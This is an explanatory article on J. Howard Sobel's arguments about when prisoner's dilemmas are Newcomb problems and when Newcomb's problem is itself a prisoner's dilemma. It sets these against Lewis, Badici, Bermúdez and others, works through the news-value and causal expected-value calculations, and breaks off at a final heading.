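# Sobel on when versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoner's dilemmas

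## What are the two problems, and why did Lewis call them one?

Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are puzzles about rational choice. Newcomb's problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how a single agent should choose under uncertainty. In it, a person chooses between boxes whose contents depend on someone's prediction of that choice. The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, which deals with choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Each of two people does better by acting a certain way whatever the other does, but if both act that way, both end up worse off than if neither had. Several philosophers had noted a likeness between the puzzles before David Lewis went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He argued that, apart from inessential details, a prisoner's dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner".

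J. Howard Sobel (1929–2010), of the University of Toronto, thought this too general. He was a causal decision theorist, meaning he held that agents should weigh what their acts would bring about, not what their acts are evidence of. Rabinowicz (2010), in *In memoriam*, ranked his version of the theory with those of Allan Gibbard and William Harper, of Lewis, and of Brian Skyrms. Lewis's first footnote cites a July 1978 manuscript of Sobel's among the works that connect the two puzzles. Sobel's reply, "Not Every Prisoner's Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem", came out in 1985. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, published in *Synthese*, took up the converse question of whether the box-chooser and the predictor are themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, and answered that they are in some versions but not in others. Sobel (1994), in *Taking Chances*, reprinted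 the two papers as chapters 3 and 4.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what the opaque box contains.

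| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column. It is therefore the dominant act, meaning that it gives the agent a better result whatever the other party has done. Yet almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, while almost everyone who takes both gets a thousand. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

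Dominance reasoning can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. An argument from dominance therefore needs the circumstances to be independent of the act, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what kind of independence it needs. Two-boxers require only that the act not cause the circumstances, while one-boxers typically also require that it not be evidence about them.

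The same quarrel shows up in the arithmetic. An act's expected value is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. But which probability? One answer is the probability of the outcome conditional on the act, that is, how likely the million is on the supposition that the agent has one-boxed. Sobel, as Badici (2023), in *Prisoner’s Dilemma and Newcomb’s Problem*, points out, called the result the act's news value, because it measures how welcome the news would be that one had performed the act. Evidential decision theorists hold that a rational agent maximises news value. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act the agent performs, and that value is proportional to money. Then:

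- News value of one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- News value of two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theorists replace these conditional probabilities with the probability that an outcome would come about if the agent were to perform the act. In Newcomb's problem the act has no influence on the contents of the box, so the probability that the million is there is one and the same number, *p*, on both lines:

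- Causal expected value of one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Causal expected value of two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The predictor's 99% record affects this second calculation only through *p*. An agent who thinks she is as likely to take one box as two should set *p* at one half, which gives expected values of $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. An agent who is almost sure she will take both should set *p* near 0.01, which gives about $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every value of *p*, which is the dominance argument restated in terms of expected value.

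### The prisoner's dilemma with the same sums

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, ran the first experiment on a prisoner's dilemma in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor makes the same offer to two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess.

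Lewis replaced the prison sentences with money. Two people, say Ann and Bob, are in separate rooms, and each can take or leave a transparent box that holds $1,000. A person who leaves the box gets nothing for it, but the other person then receives $1,000,000. Lewis called taking the box "ratting" because he considered it rational. The usual terms are "defecting" for taking the box and "cooperating" for leaving it.

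| | Bob leaves his thousand | Bob takes his thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves her thousand | Ann $1,000,000; Bob $1,000,000 | Ann $0; Bob $1,001,000 |
| Ann takes her thousand | Ann $1,001,000; Bob $0 | Ann $1,000; Bob $1,000 |

Read only Ann's winnings and this is the Newcomb table, with the same four sums in the same four places. (Anyone who misses the prison can have it back, Lewis remarked: let each prisoner face a long sentence and a short one, to serve one after the other, with escape from the long one costing a million and escape from the short one a thousand.)

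Defecting is dominant for Ann, and by symmetry for Bob. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since neither would gain by changing only their own act. Ann, for example, would drop from $1,000 to nothing. Yet both prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them $1 million. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either could gain an extra $1,000 by defecting. The same structure holds for other sums, as long as the large prize is worth more than the small one and the small one is worth something.

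In the wide sense, a prisoner's dilemma is any two-person game with an equilibrium that both players like less than some other outcome. In the strict sense, each player must also have a dominant act, as Ann and Bob do. Sobel stated his 1991 result in terms of the less-preferred equilibrium.

### From prediction to fellow prisoner

Matching tables are not enough to make two problems one. The columns of the Newcomb table stand for a prediction, and the columns of Ann's table stand for another person's free choice. Lewis's argument is an attempt to remove that difference. He described Ann's situation by three conditions:

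(1) She can take or leave a thousand dollars.

(2) She may also receive a million, but nothing she does now has any effect on whether she receives it.

(3) She receives the million if and only if Bob does not take his thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions but replaces the third with the condition that she receives the million if and only if "it is predicted" that she does not take her thousand. Lewis then widened this condition to cover Bob's choice.

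Lewis first argued that a prediction need not come before the event it predicts, since we credit a new theory with predicting observations that scientists made long ago. Putting the million in the box beforehand is a good way to ensure that condition (2) holds, and it makes a better story, but a forecast made at the same time as the choice, or after it, would work as well, provided the choice could not influence it.

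Newcomb's problem doesn't require anyone to make a prediction. A computer might run through a procedure and send a pulse of current to a machine that deposits the million, without anyone forming a belief about what Ann will do, and her decision problem would be the same. The problem does require "a certain potentially predictive process" whose outcome could warrant a prediction that she leaves the thousand, and the million has to depend on that outcome.

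Lewis thought the best process of this kind is simulation, in which someone builds a replica of Ann, puts it in a replica of her predicament, and sees what it does. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, and even a poor one may have some predictive power. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, and for Ann that person is Bob. His leaving his thousand is the outcome of a process that might warrant a prediction about Ann, so condition (3) is a special case of Newcomb's condition. The same reasoning with the names exchanged shows that Bob also faces a Newcomb problem.

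In this argument, each prisoner chooses boxes and also plays the role of the other's predictor. Lewis did not say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is in a prisoner's dilemma with the person choosing the boxes. The Newcomb table lists no payoffs for the predictor, and Lewis did not add any.

### How good a replica must the other prisoner be?

An obvious objection is that Bob may be nothing like Ann. Lewis granted that a fellow prisoner is probably not a very exact replica, but he argued that the replica need not be exact and gave a figure for how inaccurate it can be.

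Let *a* be the probability, in Ann's own estimation, that the process gets her right given that she takes her thousand, and let *b* be the probability that it gets her right given that she leaves it. Write *T* for the value of the thousand and *M* for the value of the million. If she leaves the thousand, she receives the million just in case the process is right, so the news value of leaving it is *bM*. If she takes the thousand she has *T* for certain, and the million comes to her only if the process is wrong, so the news value of taking it is *T* + (1 − *a*)*M*. (This supposes that a thousand is worth as much on top of a million as on its own.) Leaving the thousand therefore has the higher news value when

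*bM* > *T* + (1 − *a*)*M*.

Divide through by *M*, write *r* for the ratio *T*/*M*, and collect the probabilities on one side: *a* + *b* > 1 + *r*. Halving both sides gives Lewis's condition,

(*a* + *b*)/2 > (1 + *r*)/2.

Lewis called the left-hand side the average estimated reliability of the process. Taking the thousand always has the higher causal expected value, so the two theories disagree exactly when this inequality holds. If the amounts are a thousand and a million, and value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005.

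That is barely above chance. If Ann regards Bob's choice as independent of hers, and gives him the same probability of cooperating whatever she does, then *a* and *b* sum to one and their average is 0.5, however high or low that probability is. The average passes the threshold if her leaving the thousand raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. Since the condition concerns an average, the two reliabilities can be very unequal. If *b* is 0.9 and *a* is only 0.2, the news value of leaving the thousand is $900,000 and that of taking it is $801,000.

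The threshold depends on the stakes. In the version of the dilemma that Badici uses, both prisoners serve nine years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing therefore shortens a prisoner's sentence by one year and the other's silence shortens it by nine, so *r* is 1/9 and the average reliability must exceed 5/9, or about 0.56. If the small prize is worth half the large one, the threshold is 0.75.

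Below the threshold, the evidential and the causal theorist both recommend taking the thousand, so there is no puzzle. Lewis was willing to call even this "non-problem" a version of Newcomb's problem, since it meets his conditions. His title is therefore true of every dilemma of this form only if we use the name as broadly as he did. If the name belongs only to choices in which the dominated act is evidence of better circumstances, then whether Ann faces a Newcomb problem depends on what she believes about Bob. Sobel disagrees with Lewis on this point in his 1985 paper.

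### One opinion in two guises

Some people think it is rational to take one box if the predictor is reliable enough, because those who do will probably get their million. Some think it is rational to cooperate with a partner who is enough like oneself, because those who do will probably find that their partner has cooperated too. Lewis concluded that these are the same view. He also thought that the view that two-boxing is rational is the same as the view that defecting is rational, and he held it himself. He thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike, because each will be "ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted".

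The pairing makes it harder to hold one opinion about boxes and the other about prisoners, though it does not show which opinion is correct. Suppose Bob is Ann's psychological twin, and each is 99% sure that the other will decide the same way, whichever way that is. Ann's news values are again $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, and the causal margin is again $1,000 in favour of defecting. A one-boxer who would defect against such a twin has to find some relevant difference between a twin and a predictor.

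Lewis also used the result to answer critics of Newcomb's problem, who had said that nobody should trust intuitions about cases so remote from ordinary decisions, which he called "goofball cases". He replied that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common", and that they are Newcomb problems. Prisoner's dilemmas may well be common, but his reply is limited, because the two theories disagree only in those where an agent takes her own choice as a strong enough sign of the other's, given the stakes. When the stakes are a million against a thousand, almost any resemblance between the agents is enough. When the gain from defecting is a large fraction of the gain from the other's cooperation, as it often is between real people, the agents must resemble each other much more closely.

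## When is a prisoner's dilemma not a Newcomb problem?

With a million and a thousand at stake, even very poor replicas meet Lewis's threshold. Sobel's 1985 paper considers the opposite case, prisoners who are almost sure that they will act alike, where Lewis's thesis might seem safest. Sobel argued that even some of these prisoners do not face Newcomb problems, and he wrote that Lewis's view "is not quite right".

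Sobel called these near-certainty cases. He accepted that some Newcomb problems have mediocre predictors and that some dilemmas involve prisoners who expect only a slight similarity, but he set these cases aside. Badici presents his argument as a comparison of conditions.

### The condition that differs

Both kinds of near-certainty case meet two conditions. First, the agent ranks the four outcomes as Ann does, from best to worst: the million plus the thousand, the million alone, the thousand alone, and nothing. Second, her act does not causally influence the circumstances, whether these are the contents of a box or another prisoner's choice.

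The two problems differ in what the agent believes. In a near-certainty prisoner's dilemma, Ann is almost sure that Bob will do as she does, so the probability that they both defect or both cooperate is close to 1. In a near-certainty Newcomb problem, the probability that the prediction matches the agent's act must be close to 1 given each act. She must be almost sure that the predictor forecast two-boxing, supposing that she takes both boxes, and one-boxing, supposing that she takes one.

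Let *a* and *b* again be the probabilities of a match given that Ann takes her thousand and given that she leaves it, and let *d* be the probability that she takes it. The overall probability of a match is

*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*.

This is a weighted average of *a* and *b*. If both are close to 1, the average is too, so every near-certainty Newcomb problem meets the condition for a near-certainty prisoner's dilemma. The converse fails because the average can be close to 1 even if *b* is tiny, provided that 1 − *d* is tiny too. When Ann is almost sure to defect, the probability of a match if she cooperates hardly affects the average. These conditions cover one agent's payoffs and beliefs. Sobel took up the question of whether the predictor also has something at stake in 1991.

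Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reports that Isaac Levi noticed the same gap in Newcomb's problem itself in 1975. A predictor may count as "highly accurate" just because it is usually right, even if it has no skill. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 99% of the time. Levi concluded that the usual statement of the problem leaves its solution indeterminate. Neal prefers to specify the two conditional accuracies in the problem, since they measure the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way.

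Sobel also required that the dominated act have the higher news value in a Newcomb problem. It does if a correct prediction is nearly certain given each act, unless the two prizes are close in value. Badici mentions a version with $1,100 in the opaque box and $1,000 in the transparent one, where one-boxing has the higher news value only if the predictor's reliability exceeds 0.9545. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, two-boxing has a news value of $1,055, compared with $1,045 for one-boxing.

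### Independent prisoners and twins

Two versions of Ann and Bob, both with Lewis's payoffs, illustrate the difference. In each, Ann thinks she is 99% likely to defect. In one version, she thinks Bob is also 99% likely to defect and that his choice is independent of hers. In the other, they are psychological twins, and she thinks their choices are 99% likely to match whether she cooperates or defects.

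| | Independent prisoners | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that both defect | 0.9801 | 0.9801 |
| Probability that only Ann defects | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Probability that only Bob defects | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Probability that both cooperate | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Overall probability of a match | 0.9802 | 0.9900 |
| News value of defecting | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| News value of cooperating | $10,000 | $990,000 |

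Ann is about equally confident of a match in both columns, because the probabilities differ only in the two rows where she cooperates, which have a total probability of 1%. But the news value of cooperating depends only on those two rows. If the prisoners are independent, her cooperating leaves Bob's chance of cooperating at 0.01, so its news value is 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. If they are twins, her cooperating raises his chance to 0.99. The news value of defecting is the same in both cases.

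For the independent prisoners, the evidential and causal calculations are the same, and both favour defecting by $1,000. In the twins' case, the two theories disagree. News value favours cooperating by $979,000, but causal expected value still favours defecting, by $20,800 to $19,800, because Ann puts the overall probability that Bob cooperates at 0.0198.

Sobel's counterexample follows the pattern of the independent prisoners. His agent is nearly certain that both prisoners will perform one particular act, but if he performed the alternative, a match would be very improbable. Sobel's examples of prisoners who do face Newcomb problems include psychological twins.

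Ann's confidence about what she will do is not enough to make the counterexample work, since she is just as confident in the twins' case. Another of Sobel's examples, quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, illustrates this. A man in a theatre thinks he is very unlikely to go for popcorn. He is also nearly sure that the screen flashes a subliminal signal when and only when there is popcorn to buy, and that he will change his mind only if the signal influences him. He thinks it far less likely still that he will go when there is no popcorn. So his going would be an almost certain sign of popcorn, even though he hardly expects to go.

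### Why each expects the other to match

Sobel concluded that it matters why each prisoner is convinced that the other thinks as he does. Ann may know from long experience that she always takes the cash, and may have heard the same about Bob from his former partners. These are separate pieces of evidence that happen to point to the same act. If she surprised herself by cooperating, she would learn something about herself but would have no reason to change her mind about Bob. In the twin case, her evidence instead supports the belief that Bob will decide as she does, whatever she decides, so if she changes her mind about what she will do, she also has to change it about what he will do.

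A shared cause is not enough to make Ann's choice evidence about Bob's. Neal points out that if Ann knows the probability with which people like her and Bob cooperate, and knows that they choose independently, she learns nothing new about Bob from her own decision, whatever physical factors underlie both decisions. Her decision is evidence only if she is partly ignorant of the common factors. According to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, if those factors act on the prisoners' inclinations and Ann already feels inclined to take the money, her decision is no further evidence about Bob. But if the two share a way of deliberating that involves some chance, she can learn its outcome only by deciding, so her decision is still evidence about his.

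Neal also calculates how ignorant Ann must be for evidential decision theory to recommend that she cooperate. Suppose she starts with roughly the knowledge she would have after watching a number of similar people face the same dilemma, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice then counts as one more observation and shifts her estimate of how common cooperation is. The theory recommends cooperating if that number of people is less than about a thousand.

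The limit is the same for a lopsided record. After *n* observations, the probability that Bob cooperates is 1/(*n* + 1) higher if Ann cooperates than if she defects, regardless of how many of the people she observed cooperated. Suppose she has watched 100 people, 99 of whom defected. Bob's chance of cooperating is 2/101 if she cooperates and 1/101 if she defects, which gives news values of about $19,802 and $10,901. The theories disagree, although if she cooperated she would still be 98% sure that Bob had defected. The case passes Lewis's test, with an average reliability of 0.505, but it is not a near-certainty Newcomb problem because *b* is only about 0.02.

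A case can therefore fail Sobel's near-certainty condition and still contain the conflict. The stakes determine how long a record is needed to remove it. With Badici's prison sentences, where the small gain is a ninth of the large one, a record of eight people is enough.

Neal sees a further difference between fellow prisoners and predictors. Newcomb's predictor examines the individual, whereas Bob's choice predicts what any other prisoner of Ann's type would do as well as it predicts what Ann would do. Neal therefore compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the million depends on what most people in a population would choose. He agrees that the theories conflict there too, so the comparison does not change where Sobel draws the line.

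### Does the counterexample refute Lewis?

Badici finds the counterexample convincing but denies that it counts against Lewis. On his reading, Lewis linked the predictor's reliability to how well each prisoner replicates the other, and Bob is a good replica if he reasons as Ann does. Sobel's condition for prisoner's dilemmas concerns only what the two decide. Badici argues that if Sobel had defined near-certainty by similarity of reasoning, that condition would have been the same as the one for Newcomb problems.

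Similar reasoning is not enough by itself to make a prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem. Suppose that Ann and Bob reason identically and both conclude that they should defect, but each has a separate 1% chance of fumbling and leaving the box behind. Their probabilities are then the same as those of the independent prisoners, even though they are perfect replicas as reasoners. Lewis allowed for something like this when he included, among the reasons a fellow prisoner might fall below his threshold, that "you and I alike are apt to choose at random".

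Lewis's definition of reliability offers a better defence. He averaged two conditional probabilities, so he did not count a high overall rate of matching as reliability. By his measure, the independent Bob's reliability is (0.99 + 0.01)/2 = 0.5, no better than a coin's. Lewis's test and Sobel's argument both imply that this dilemma involves no conflict between the theories. Lewis and Sobel disagree about whether to call it a Newcomb problem. Lewis was willing to, while Sobel made the conflict part of the definition. Badici concedes that anyone who defines the problem in Sobel's way can find reasons to reject or at least qualify Lewis's thesis, but he regards such definitions as stipulations to which the thesis was never meant to apply.

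Usage does not settle what counts as a Newcomb problem. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow found that the contributors used the name inconsistently. José Luis Bermúdez counts a choice as a Newcomb problem only if the two theories disagree about it. James Joyce gives five conditions that imply a disagreement but are not equivalent to Bermúdez's definition. Huw Price and Yang Liu think an agent in Newcomb's problem should regard her choice as causing the prediction, in which case the theories agree.

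Lewis's use of everyday dilemmas to teach the lessons of Newcomb's problem favours the narrower definition, because a dilemma in which both theories recommend defecting cannot help anyone choose between them. Badici replies that one can easily adjust the parameters of such a case to produce a conflict. That is true where Ann's choice is at least weak evidence of Bob's. But the independent prisoners have an average reliability of 0.5, which is below the threshold whatever the prizes, so the theories would disagree only if Ann's beliefs about Bob changed. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, raises a separate doubt about whether everyday dilemmas can teach these lessons, objecting that most of them are repeated games.

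### Are twins in a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Sobel and Badici agree that psychological twins face a prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem at once. Bermúdez denied this in a 2013 article in the journal *Analysis*. He argued that Ann's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if she knows that she and Bob are similar enough for each to serve as a simulation of the other. But if she knows that, he said, she can no longer take seriously the two of the four outcomes in which they act differently. And if she thinks those outcomes are "to all intents and purposes impossible", she cannot believe that she is in a prisoner's dilemma.

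In Newcomb's problem, the agent is confident that she gets the million if and only if some predictive process has the favourable outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann is confident that she gets it if and only if Bob leaves his thousand. Bermúdez thought that, to connect the two, Ann must also believe that Bob leaves his thousand if and only if the process warrants a prediction that she leaves hers. Believing this means being confident that Bob is a reliable replica.

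Badici answers that no connecting belief is necessary. Bob's choice counts as a potentially predictive process in Lewis's sense even if he is a poor replica, and the million depends on the outcome of that process, whether or not the prediction comes true. Ann needs to know the rules, and that she and Bob are both rational people in symmetrical positions. Céspedes (2013) also rejects Bermúdez's argument as unsound and sides with Lewis. The paper's title, *There are replicas and replicas*, is a phrase from Lewis's passage on how much replicas vary.

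Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree even when every outcome is a serious possibility, as a case with weak replicas shows. Suppose Ann thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and the probability of a match is 0.51 given either act. Each matching outcome then has a probability of 0.255, and each mismatch has a probability of 0.245. The news value of cooperating is $510,000 and that of defecting is $491,000, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, as always.

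Bermúdez also claims that players who are sure of matching are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici calls this questionable and notes that Sobel would reject it, but does not pursue the point. One reason to reject it is that the payoffs make a game a prisoner's dilemma, and Ann's confidence in a match does not change them. She would still do better by defecting, whether Bob cooperates or defects, however improbable she thinks a mismatch. The claim would also exclude too much. Game theorists commonly assume that both players are rational and that each knows this about the other. Each then expects both to defect, so only one of the four outcomes is a serious possibility, but nobody concludes that the game has stopped being a prisoner's dilemma. Bermúdez could answer that these players begin with four open possibilities and rule some out by reasoning, whereas twins rule out two before they start.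 But the twins' belief that they will match does not imply that either is unable to act differently from the other.

In later papers Bermúdez argued that a prisoner's dilemma is by definition a strategic choice, in which a player has no knowledge of what the other chooses, and that this rules out the link between act and prediction that Newcomb's problem requires. Neal calls this "merely a terminological dispute", since it doesn't settle what two people in such a position should do or whether the two decision theories conflict in their case.

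## When is Newcomb's problem a prisoner's dilemma?

Lewis paired two choosers, each acting as the other's predictor. In his 1991 paper, Sobel returned to the original pair, a chooser and a predictor. In the versions of Newcomb's problem that he counted as prisoner's dilemmas, "Taking Two and Predicting Two make an equilibrium", but both players prefer the outcome in which the chooser takes one box and the predictor has predicted this. Sobel suggested that this shared preference may leave room for "cooperative reasoning", in which each player asks what the two of them should do and then does their part.

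Sobel's 1991 thesis is consistent with his 1985 claim, quoted by Badici, that "[e]very near-certainty Newcomb's Problem is a near-certainty Prisoner's Dilemma", though it can look like a retraction. The conditions behind the 1985 claim concern only the chooser's payoffs and beliefs. She can therefore be in the position of one prisoner even if the predictor is a machine with no preferences and nobody is in the position of the other. The 1991 thesis is about a game, which requires preferences on both sides.

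### What the predictor has to want

Whether the two players are in a dilemma depends on how the predictor ranks the four outcomes. A simple scheme, which is not Sobel's own, makes this exact. Let Ann choose between the boxes, and let the predictor be a person who follows the usual rule for the opaque box. He gains *x* if his forecast is right and *y* if Ann takes only one box, and he loses *z* if he fills the opaque box. Any of these numbers may be zero or negative. His payoffs are then:

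| | He predicts one | He predicts two |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes one box | *x* + *y* − *z* | *y* |
| Ann takes both boxes | −*z* | *x* |

Ann's payoffs are those of the original problem, so taking both boxes is still her dominant act. If she takes both, the predictor gets *x* by predicting two and −*z* by predicting one. Taking two and predicting two is therefore an equilibrium, with each player strictly worse off for departing from it alone, when

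*x* + *z* > 0.

Ann would rather have a million than a thousand, so she prefers the outcome in which she takes one box and he predicts it. He prefers it too if *x* + *y* − *z* is greater than *x*, that is, if

*y* > *z*.

These two inequalities together make the game a prisoner's dilemma in the wide sense. In the strict sense, the predictor must have a dominant act as well. He already does better by predicting two when Ann takes both boxes, so he must also do better by predicting two when she takes one. That requires *y* to exceed *x* + *y* − *z*, or

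*z* > *x*.

The scheme covers every possible predictor, because only the differences between the predictor's payoffs matter to the game, and suitable values of *x*, *y* and *z* can produce any differences. The wide condition can also be stated without numbers. The predictor must rank a correct forecast of one-boxing above a correct forecast of two-boxing, and a correct forecast of two-boxing above filling the box for someone who takes both. The fourth outcome, in which Ann takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, can come anywhere in his ranking. If he never ranks two outcomes as equal, he has 24 possible rankings, and four of them meet the condition. Of those four, only the ranking that puts Ann's empty box at the top gives a strict dilemma.

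### Five predictors

Each row below gives a predictor's values for (*x*, *y*, *z*) and the payoffs that follow. Ann's payoffs are the same throughout.

| Predictor | (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Takes one, predicts one | Takes one, predicts two | Takes two, predicts one | Takes two, predicts two | Prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | (2, 3, 1) | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | Yes, but only Ann has a dominant act |
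| Strict | (1, 3, 2) | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | Yes, in the strict sense |
| Accuracy only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Miser | (1, 0, 2) | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | No |
| Giver | (1, 0, −2) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |

The one-sided predictor might be a philosopher who hopes that people will take one box, has a reputation for accuracy to protect, and has to supply the million himself. He is happiest when he correctly predicts one-boxing. But if he expects Ann to take both boxes, he leaves the opaque one empty, and he gets a payoff of 2 while she gets $1,000. The strict predictor has the same wishes but cares more about keeping the million than about being right, so he would rather leave the box empty whatever Ann does.

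A predictor who cares only about accuracy is indifferent between correctly predicting one-boxing and correctly predicting two-boxing. It is still an equilibrium for Ann to take both boxes and for him to predict that she will, even though she could be $999,000 richer without making him worse off. But Sobel's definition of a prisoner's dilemma requires that he, too, prefer the outcome where she takes one box and he predicts it. If he had even a slight preference for that outcome, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

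The miser fails the test because the equilibrium, where he is right and keeps his money, is his favourite outcome. The giver also fails. He values giving the million away twice as much as being right, so he fills the box even for someone who will take both. Ann then takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000, her best possible result.

Moderate generosity does produce a dilemma. Suppose the numbers are (1, 0, −½), so giving the million away is worth half as much to the predictor as being right. He gets 1.5 for correctly forecasting one-boxing, 1 for correctly forecasting two-boxing, and 0.5 if he fills the box and Ann takes both. He therefore leaves the box empty for a two-boxer, though he would rather have filled it for a one-boxer. He and Ann are in a one-sided dilemma even though what she takes doesn't matter to him in itself.

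Lewis's second prisoner, Bob, also fits the scheme. His numbers, in thousands of dollars, are (0, 1000, 1). He gains nothing by matching Ann's choice, receives the million if she leaves her thousand, and gives up his own thousand to secure the million for her. Adding 1 to each of the resulting payoffs gives the sums in Lewis's table and doesn't change the game. A concern for accuracy is therefore not necessary for a dilemma, just as it is not sufficient.

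### The trouble with the strict version

In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs must be right and Ann's taking one box must be evidence that the million is there. If the predictor acts on his own preferences, her choice may no longer be evidence of this.

Let *q* be the probability, in the predictor's estimation, that Ann takes one box. His act does not influence hers, so *y* makes no difference to the comparison between his options. If *x* is positive, filling the box has the higher causal expected value for him when

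*q* > (1 + *z*/*x*)/2.

The predictor who cares only about accuracy fills the box whenever he thinks one-boxing more likely than not. The one-sided predictor in the table fills it only if he is more than 75% sure of one-boxing. At 70% he expects Ann to take one box but still leaves it empty, because leaving it empty has an expected value of 2.7 for him and filling it only 2.5. But if he reads people well, he will be sure enough about most of them that his own interest will lead him to fill the box for one-boxers and leave it empty for two-boxers. Ann's choice can then be both a Newcomb problem and a prisoner's dilemma.

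As *z* approaches *x*, the confidence the predictor needs to fill the box approaches certainty, and when *z* exceeds *x* no degree of confidence is enough. The strict predictor leaves the box empty even for someone he is sure will take it alone. He is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, so his average reliability in Lewis's sense is 0.5. If Ann knows his preferences, the news value of taking one box is $0 and of taking both, $1,000. She should take both under either evidential or causal decision theory. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, but like the independent prisoners, she does not face a Newcomb problem in Sobel's sense. The predictor's private beliefs about her may be accurate, but her getting the million depends on whether he puts it in the box.

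A strict dilemma can include a Newcomb problem only if something besides the predictor's self-interest ties his act to Ann's. Psychological similarity can do this: if Bob is Ann's psychological twin, her choice is strong evidence of his, even though taking his thousand is his dominant act. A predictor who is nothing like Ann could instead have a machine fill the box according to an honest forecast. With the numbers (1, 3, 2), he would have a motive to do so if he thought Ann would respond by taking one box, since he would get 2 instead of 1. But he would then have no further choice to make, and it is doubtful that he would still be playing a game with her. The strict version therefore suits Lewis's pair of similar choosers better than it suits the original story, where a one-sided version is more natural.

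Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, used Lewis's comparison to argue that causal decision theorists are right to take both boxes in a single play, but that one should take only one if the problem is repeated indefinitely. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box and Ann takes only that box until either of them deviates, after which Ann takes both boxes and the predictor leaves the opaque one empty in every later round. By taking both boxes now, Ann gains $1,000 and gives up $999,000 in each later round, so one-boxing is worth her while if, after each round, the chance of another is at least 0.001. By leaving the box empty for a one-boxer, the strict predictor gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so filling it is worth his while if that chance is at least one half. This reasoning doesn't support one-boxing in a single play, because it depends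 on Ann's choice influencing what later boxes contain.

### Brams's symmetrical version

The political scientist Steven Brams connected the two puzzles four years before Lewis did. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) described the payoffs of the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of those in Newcomb's problem. He then extended the assumption that one player's choice is predictable to both players, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower. He proposed this as a way out of the dilemma and discussed its possible implications for arms races and the overuse of common resources. Brams made the two sides alike, whereas Sobel's thesis keeps one player choosing boxes and the other forecasting. A symmetrical game cannot represent the one-sided dilemma, in which only the chooser has a dominant act.

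Mutual prediction requires more of the players than Newcomb's problem does. If Ann and the strict predictor each expect the other to match with probability *p*, whatever they do themselves, taking one box has the higher news value for Ann when *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is Lewis's threshold. For the predictor, filling the box has a news value of 4*p* − 2 and leaving it empty has a news value of 3 − 2*p*, so filling it has the higher news value only when *p* exceeds 5/6. He therefore has to regard his own act as strong evidence of what Ann will do, which is not part of the ordinary Newcomb story.

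In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a 1983 chapter, Brams conceded that it may be "unreasonable to assume" that an ordinary person has predictive powers as well as the superior being they face. He thought the assumption quite reasonable for the superpowers, which watched each other with intelligence services and reconnaissance satellites. But better surveillance would not satisfy a causal decision theorist if the case for cooperating rests on news values.

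### Is the predictor a player?

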